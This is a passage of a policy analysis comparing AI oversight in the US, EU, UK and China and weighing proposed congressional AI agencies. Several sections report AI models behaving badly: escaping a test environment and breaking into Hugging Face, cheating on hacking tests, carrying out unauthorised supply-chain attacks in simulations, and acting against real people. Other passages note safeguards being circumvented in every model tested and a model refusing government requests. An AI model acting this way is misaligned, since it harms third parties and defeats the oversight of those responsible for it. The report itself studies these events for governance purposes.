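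The federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. Developers do not pay these centres, so the centres would avoid the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. However, they depend on government agencies for their contracts, so they would offer less protection against political pressure.

The order left most details to the voluntary framework, which the administration completed in August but did not publish. The White House planned to discuss it with industry on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but CBS News (2026) reported more than a month later that the public still could not see it. In September, Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not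 explained how it will check that they do.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The government has been much more forceful as a customer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, also called the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026).

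On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to accept his terms. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military cannot do without it.

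Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress designed to be independent of the president, rejected a request to use Claude. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The following morning his department's negotiator sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

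Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, dated after the president's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, the government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government largely abandoned this argument in court, where Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI from someone else. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

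Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found no retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail. A model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the military uses a different version, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it.

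Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

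Hegseth had a serious principle on his side: the elected president, not Anthropic's unelected managers, should decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That principle would justify ending the contract, but it is a much weaker justification for forbidding a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company might have given in, and other developers now know that refusing can be costly. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government was also using its leverage to remove a developer's safety restrictions, the opposite of what supporters of an AI agency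 want. If the same administration had also controlled a licensing agency, it could have threatened to keep Anthropic's next model off the market.

### Released on Tuesday, blocked on Friday

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The letter imposing export controls on both models arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

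The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send such a letter without first writing a general rule. An American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

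If the anonymous and public accounts are both right, the government's testers either missed the weakness or knew about it and thought it acceptable. Missing it would not be surprising, since tests of this kind are new and outsiders often find tricks that testers did not try. Blocking the models may have been the right decision, but the government gave few details publicly, and Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) found that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation objected to the order. Executive Order 14409 has a clause disclaiming compulsory licences, but it limits only what officials may do under that section. The clause therefore did not protect Anthropic, and a developer can cooperate with the voluntary tests and still lose its product within a week.

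### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

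New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and later amended with the legislature, is similar:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
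| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The states also rely on plans that the companies write themselves, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it could violate. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits may deter developers more than the fines do.

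New York's law cannot have been enforced yet, but California's has already led to a public accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own published plan required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and the two disagreed about what the plan's wording meant. The allegation alone does not show that OpenAI broke the law, but without the law, breaking such a promise might have had no legal consequence.

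The public will find it hard to judge how well California enforces SB 53, because the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of them from 2027. That office mostly deals with dangers like wildfires and earthquakes. New York chose a department that already supervises banks and insurers, so its regulator may have more experience with companies that resist regulation, though not with AI.

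### The federal effort to displace state laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, normally requires an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It also reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

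Consistency is a good argument for preemption. A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for New York, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for everyone. But preemption without a federal replacement would remove the duty to report serious incidents. The president also cannot fire state officials, an advantage no federal regulator now has. State officials do face other pressures, particularly in California, where the state budget depends heavily on taxes from people who work for or invest in technology companies.

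### Aims, competence and power

The evidence for these problems varies a good deal in quality:

| Problem | Mainly a matter of | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The department that tests American models also promotes their makers | Aims | Public mandate, but no proof that it changed a result |
| White House staff oversee CAISSI informally | Aims | Two anonymous former officials |
| The government punished Anthropic for its views | Aims | Extensive court records, but two courts disagree |
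| CAISSI has little money and no permanent director | Competence | Public record |
| The government approved Fable 5, then blocked it | Competence | The approval rests on one anonymous person close to Anthropic |
| Developers can refuse federal tests | Power | Text of the executive order |
| State fines are small for large developers | Power | Text of the laws, but too early to know their effect |

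The federal government has power over AI developers. It blocked two models within days of a release and cut a company off from military contracts. But it has neither a legal right to test a model nor a duty to give reasons for what it does with the results. Its existing powers are better suited to punishing a company than to finding out whether a model is safe.

Industry capture explains only part of this record. Sacks's reported objection to the May order and the private meeting on the August framework are consistent with it, but nobody has shown that companies wrote the weaker order or had CAISSI's reports stopped. The treatment of Anthropic looks more like political capture if Lin is right about the motive, but it was a harsh but lawful decision about military risk if the appeals court's majority is right.

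## AI regulators in the European Union, Britain and China

American officials can block a frontier model, but they have no legal right to test one. The European Union has given that right to the European Commission's AI Office. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested dozens of models without such a right. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews a chatbot before its developer may offer it to the public.

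| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | China's CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | Can demand documents and access, restrict a model and fine its developer | None | Can keep a service from the public or remove it |
| Staff and money | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models | Roughly $80 million a year | Offices in every province, but little public information about AI staff |
| Who controls its leaders | European Commission | Government ministers | Communist Party leadership |
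| What it publishes | Guidance and a code of practice | Many test results, some naming the model | Lists of registered services, without test results |
| Main work so far | Formal questions to developers since August 2026 | Tests of more than 30 models | Registration of several hundred services |

The British budget figure is approximate because it is based on the Associated Press's estimate that the American testing office, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), gets about an eighth as much.

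### The EU's AI Office

The Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The office has no board of its own, and its head is a Commission official. The European Parliament can vote out the whole Commission but cannot dismiss the head of the AI Office. The same department pays for European AI research and computing centres, so it both promotes and regulates AI, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. The conflict may be milder here because most frontier developers are American, but that also exposes the Commission to pressure from the American government. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

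The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the powers it has held since then. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrections, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. The largest fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion under the AI Act.

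The Act lets developers release models without a licence or other approval from the Commission. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must normally notify the Commission, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. For models that were on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office's enforcement has so far consisted mostly of requests for information. It sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose the greatest risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects developers to have their documents ready. The office has also opened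 channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

Sending the requests within three weeks was quick, but reading documents takes less skill than testing a model. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 people, or two or three for each of the roughly 15 leading developers that R Street counted.

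The first serious case came shortly before the European Commission gained the power, in August 2026, to punish developers for not reporting serious incidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 recounts that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Developers already had a duty to report serious incidents, though it is less clear that it covered models still in testing.

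### Delaying the rest of the AI Act

Most of the AI Act is about uses of AI rather than frontier models. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. The final version moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The omnibus did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

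The best argument for the delay was that neither companies nor governments were ready. Companies were supposed to show that they complied by following detailed technical standards, but the bodies writing those standards had missed their deadlines. A small company could have spent a lot of money preparing for a rule and then found that the standard required something else. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement.

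Opponents replied that the delay would harm the people the rules were meant to protect. An applicant whom a biased hiring system rejects in 2027 will have fewer rights than under the original law. Companies that prepared on time are also at a disadvantage to those that waited, and governments that missed their deadlines avoid embarrassment. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the same argument for postponement will apply.

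In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but the missing standards gave the Commission a reason to delay even without lobbying. The omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

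### How Britain got to test the models

Rishi Sunak's government launched what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. The agreement was voluntary, but it gave developers free testing by specialists who could draw on the government's secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and a good result might reassure customers. Some developers may also have hoped that cooperation would make a law seem unnecessary. The institute attributes their continued cooperation to the rigour of its tests.

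The institute could offer good testing because it had hired good people. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Testers in other countries, including the United States, use its free evaluation software.

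By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models but had shared the results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report, published that month, found that safeguards were improving. Testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, and several hours for a newer model. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

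In 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In these attacks, the model tampered with software that other people would install. AISI needs OpenAI's goodwill, but it published this unwelcome finding and named the model. That is better evidence of independence than the US agency CAISI's critical report on DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Outsiders still can't tell what AISI has chosen not to publish.

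AISI has also caused an incident itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that, during one of its hacking tests, AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It paused its riskiest tests (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026) and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI had good testers, but they did not prevent the accident. A regulator would want a developer to report such an accident openly, as AISI did, but AISI was investigating itself, and Britain has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate AI accidents.

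### From safety to security

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, so some critics suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington.

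After the change, the government's best testers paid less attention to discrimination by AI. But a narrower job can also protect an institute, because measuring whether a model helps someone make a weapon requires fewer political judgments than deciding what counts as bias. The AI Security Institute's work also changed less than its new name suggested. Its publications since then include studies of flattery by chatbots and of whether chatbots misinform voters, along with a good deal of work on models that act against their users' intentions.

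### When Washington objected

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an American official who said that the developers were "American companies" and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, the second it had not submitted in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House reversed its request after a 17-day interruption, as the Telegraph reported on 11 October and The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

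A British law requiring access would not necessarily have helped. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, so a law covering models on sale in Britain would not have applied to it. The EU's powers are similarly limited because they depend mainly on a developer offering its model in Europe. A government's threat to close its market to a company is weak if the company's own government has already told it to stay out of that market.

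Legislation might still help with the models that companies do sell in Britain. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model or stop its release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, also points out that AISI is not a regulator and that companies don't have to act when AISI disagrees with them about a model's safety.

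British ministers announced security plans in October that included changes to legislation, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A cybersecurity bill would make essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it is not a law on frontier AI. The government rejected a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords had supported.

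On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had AISI publish a letter it had written to him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check developers' safety work. For now he has only asked companies to be transparent, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is a good sign that AISI's directors gave an alarming answer and the government published it. But Burnham wanted to raise the alarm, so the episode does not show what would happen to a warning that ministers wanted to keep quiet. AISI has no statute of its own to protect it in that situation.

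### Registration and review in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a state agency and an office of the Communist Party, where it serves a commission chaired by Xi Jinping. It was already in charge of internet censorship when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It published draft rules for similar services in April 2023, and the final rules took effect that August. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models almost three years after China's rules took effect.

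Under the Chinese rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a company must complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. The company first tests its own model. A technical standard from 2024 sets the main requirements:

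| What the company prepares | Minimum size | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| List of keywords to block | 10,000 keywords | |
| General test questions | 2,000 questions | At least 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | Refuses at least 95% of a sample |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | Refuses at most 5% of a sample |

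The last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all. Like the FDA, the CAC has to worry about both wrongful approval and wrongful refusal, but unlike the testers of most frontier models, it has a numerical pass mark. That pass mark is only as good as the definition of an acceptable answer. Many of the 31 risks the standard lists, such as discrimination and leaks of personal data, would concern people anywhere. But the first group covers content that threatens the state, its unity or its image, so a truthful answer about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre would count as a failure.

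Officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they had questioned models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies, often on politically sensitive subjects. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and the number has since more than doubled. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps for making fake images of people.

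Chinese companies have some influence over the rules. The April 2023 draft would have required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed, and given companies three months to retrain a model that broke the rules. The final version required only effective steps to improve accuracy and dropped the three-month deadline. The changes may have been a sensible correction or a favour to an industry the government wants to grow, but the public record of the discussions has too little detail to show which.

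Secrecy makes it just as hard to judge whether the CAC's officials are honest. In 2019 a court sentenced the agency's former head, Lu Wei, to 14 years in prison for taking bribes worth 32 million yuan, nearly $5 million. The Party had already investigated and expelled him, accusing him of disloyalty as well as corruption. Strong political control did not keep bribes out of the agency. Chinese citizens could not vote out the people who had appointed Lu, and domestic newspapers could not freely investigate him while he was in power.

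### China and catastrophic risk

The 2023 rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, so they do not require a developer to register a dangerous model that it keeps in the laboratory. None of the 31 listed risks is specifically about making pathogens or losing control of an AI system. Under the 2024 standard, developers should pay attention to whether future models could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but the standard sets no pass mark for these dangers.

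Chinese leaders have shown more interest in such risks since then. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented" risks and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. That September, a revised safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance discussed loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is voluntary. Security agencies may also test models for these dangers in secret.

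Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and once they do, the CAC can't control the models. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a closed American model released in January were dangerous, people anywhere might be able to download an equally dangerous open one by August.

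### The same discovery in three places

If a popular model gave novices real help in making a pathogen, AISI would probably have the best chance of noticing. Its staff could call the developer, who might fix the problem that day to avoid a disaster and bad publicity. If the developer disagreed with the test result, AISI could brief ministers and publish a warning, but neither AISI nor the ministers have a law designed for taking the model off the market.

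The AI Office could have the model restricted or withdrawn. It would first need convincing evidence, which its small team might take weeks to collect because it has only just begun using its powers. The developer could also challenge the decision in court. That delay protects companies from careless or vindictive orders like those Anthropic says it received in the United States, but people would be exposed to the danger during the court case.

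The CAC could probably remove the service within hours if its officials were looking for this danger. It would not have to tell the public why, and it could use the same power against a chatbot that criticised the Party. Chinese companies can't ignore their regulator, and many critics of American policy wish the same were true of OpenAI or Google. But a regulator that companies can't bully is an improvement for citizens only if someone can stop it from abusing its power over everyone else.

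Combining AISI's expertise with the EU's enforcement powers would be one remedy, though it could make companies less forthcoming. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and Britain and Germany agreed in June 2026 to work together on AI safety. Developers may be open with AISI partly because it can't punish them, just as pilots report mistakes more freely to NASA than to the FAA, and they might volunteer less if its findings led directly to fines. The Commons committee wants both to protect voluntary cooperation and to give the government a legal right of access to models. Both are possible if the law sets a minimum level of access that companies must provide and they still have reasons to offer more.

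Comparing three bodies can't show which feature causes which result. The CAC regulates companies based in its own country, while AISI and the AI Office deal mainly with American companies backed by a powerful government. Another hundred testers would probably help the AI Office find dangerous models sooner, but they would not have got Mythos 5.1 to Brussels while the White House objected.

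## Proposed AI agencies and the alternatives to them

Most frontier developers are American, so an agency created by Congress could do more than any foreign regulator to control them. Members of Congress published several plans for one in 2026:

| Proposal | Who would check the developer | Who could stop a release | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Licensed private auditors | No section on this | Displaced for three years |
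| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed assessors the developer hires | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Displaced with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Evaluators the government assigns | Commerce Department, which could also order corrections | Stronger ones kept |
| SAFE AI Act (November outline) | Outside reviewers | Federal government, in an emergency | Stronger ones kept |
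| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new department | The new department | Not in the sponsors' summary |

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare these plans with one another and with the alternatives. A developer is ten days from releasing a model when its testers find that the model can coach a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. A fix would take a month. The delay would cost the company $500 million, but rivals would gain most of that, so the public as a whole would lose only $100 million. If the company releases the model unfixed, there is a 1 in 100 chance of an outbreak that does $100 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. The public would be much better off if the company waited, but the company would gain by releasing the model now unless someone makes it pay for the harm.

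### The Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would write CAISI (now CAISSI) into law. The Commerce Secretary would choose the director, who would have to speed up AI adoption as well as measure its risks. The centre would work from public information, information that companies volunteer, and reports from licensed private auditors.

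In return for these federal rules, the draft would suspend some state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it didn't justify overriding the states. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

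In the pathogen case, the developer might have to report what its testers found, because the draft counts "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a safety incident. But the developer would have 15 days to report it, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary. The government could therefore learn of the danger five days after the release.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed seven weeks later, from the same two members. The July text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire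 a licensed assessor to judge whether the plan was good enough.

The assessor would have a legal right to see the company's unredacted records and systems and to question its staff. At least every six months, the assessor would have to send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company would have less chance to get it softened. A developer that broke these rules could have to pay up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued, or up to $365 million for one that lasted a year.

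The bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it limits these to stolen or altered models, actual harm, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. That would probably exclude the pathogen case, where testers find a dangerous ability before anything goes wrong. The government would more likely hear from the assessor, who must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the assessor wasn't looking at the new model that week, people outside the company might not find out in time.

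Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves the first decision about a risky release to the developer. The standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Even if the developer counted its own $500 million as a benefit, the release would not meet this standard, because the expected harm is $1 billion. But if its managers put the chance of an outbreak at 1 in 1,000, the expected harm falls to $100 million and the release passes. No existing test could show which estimate was right.

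The Commerce Secretary could overrule the developer with an emergency order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with written reasons. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would be a clear improvement on the letter Anthropic received in June, though officials might still avoid it by citing a different kind of risk.

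The Secretary would have reasons to hesitate. An order would anger a large company within hours, and perhaps the president too, while the outbreak has a 99% chance of never happening. But after a disaster, the Secretary would find it very hard to justify having ignored an assessor's written warning.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Under the revision, the government would assign the evaluators, and the Commerce office could order corrections. An evaluator whom the developer didn't choose has less to lose by reporting a danger, and officials might be able to require the one-month fix without first proving an emergency. The revision would also keep stronger state laws in force, whereas the July text would have displaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

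### The SAFE AI Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the wording. The act would help in the pathogen case only if the final text required developers to report dangerous abilities as well as accidents.

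*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would create a cabinet-level department, ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and pause advanced AI development until the department has rules and a review process. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would need permits and would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their data centres. The secretary would also decide which systems count as advanced.

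Under this bill, the department might well discover the pathogen problem before the developer's own testers did, and it could refuse permission. Like FDA officials, its secretary would usually have more to fear from a wrongful approval than from a wrongful refusal, and so might be too cautious. A president who wanted to punish a company could also use the department's power over permits to do so.

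### Checking the bills against past failures

Government assignment of evaluators is the safeguard with the best evidence behind it. The July FRONTIER text forbids developers to tie an auditor's fee to the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, as factories in Gujarat could. The Gujarat experiment tested assignment together with payment from a central fund and surprise rechecks. The July text includes a power similar to the rechecks, which lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier one. But officials would choose when to use it, and developers would have more to fear from random checks. If developers still pay their assigned evaluators directly under the November revision, it will also lack the central fund that was part of the successful Gujarat experiment.

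Case histories support giving assessors a legal right to company records. Investigators of the Fukushima disaster got some of their most damaging evidence only because they could demand documents. But a legal right doesn't guarantee that officials will use the evidence well.

There is less evidence that separating safety work from industry promotion matters much. The NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running long after Congress had separated the two. The Great American AI Act would combine them in one centre, and the FRONTIER Act would keep both in the Commerce Department. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bipartisan bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). That department isn't responsible for helping American business,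 though it answers to the same president.

After *Slaughter*, no bill can do much to protect the head of an executive agency from dismissal. The July FRONTIER text doesn't even require the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary, whose advice the Commerce Secretary could ignore. State attorneys general offer better protection because the president can't fire them, and they could receive reports and sue developers. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. An administration friendly to a developer could in principle keep the states out of court by suing the developer and pursuing the case slowly. Nobody has tested how well such shared enforcement would work for AI.

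The main protection against excessive caution is that emergency orders would expire. The idea is reasonable but mostly conjecture. The closest evidence comes from deadlines at the FDA, which sped up reviews but may have led reviewers to approve more unsafe drugs. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the opposite problem. Its pause would continue until the department was ready, so a slow or underfunded department could prolong it for years.

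Secrecy would remain a problem because the July text exempts assessment reports from freedom of information requests, and developers would publish redacted versions themselves. The Under Secretary could review a redaction if officials thought it went too far, but a citizen or journalist would have no such right.

All of the agency proposals depend on expertise that the government mostly doesn't have. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office responsible for most of the bill's work is created by a single line in the July text's definitions. That office would have 180 days to finish three sets of regulations, although an ordinary American rule usually takes more than a year. Even if it met the deadline, enforcement would start slowly. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the office licensed its first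 assessor at the end of that year, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one. By then, at METR's rate, time horizons would have doubled about six times since the signing.

The July text also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold for regulation but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, within two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power, and the law wouldn't apply to the new model.

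If a product can be released once a review deadline passes, an understaffed agency can end up approving it by default. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would require CAISI to test models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if they didn't finish in time. American drug law had a similar weakness until 1962, when a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't act in time.

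### Companies that stop themselves

The developer in the pathogen case already knows about the danger and could wait without being ordered to. Companies have sometimes done this. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. OpenAI now requires a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe, and a review before the model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

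These pauses show that a developer will accept some loss for safety without a legal order. But both stopped internal work, and neither shows what the company's managers would do ten days before a release worth $500 million. The reviewers work for the same managers, as Boeing's authorized representatives did when they kept the simulator result from the FAA. An employee who leaked the danger would risk their career, though whistleblower laws like California's reduce that risk.

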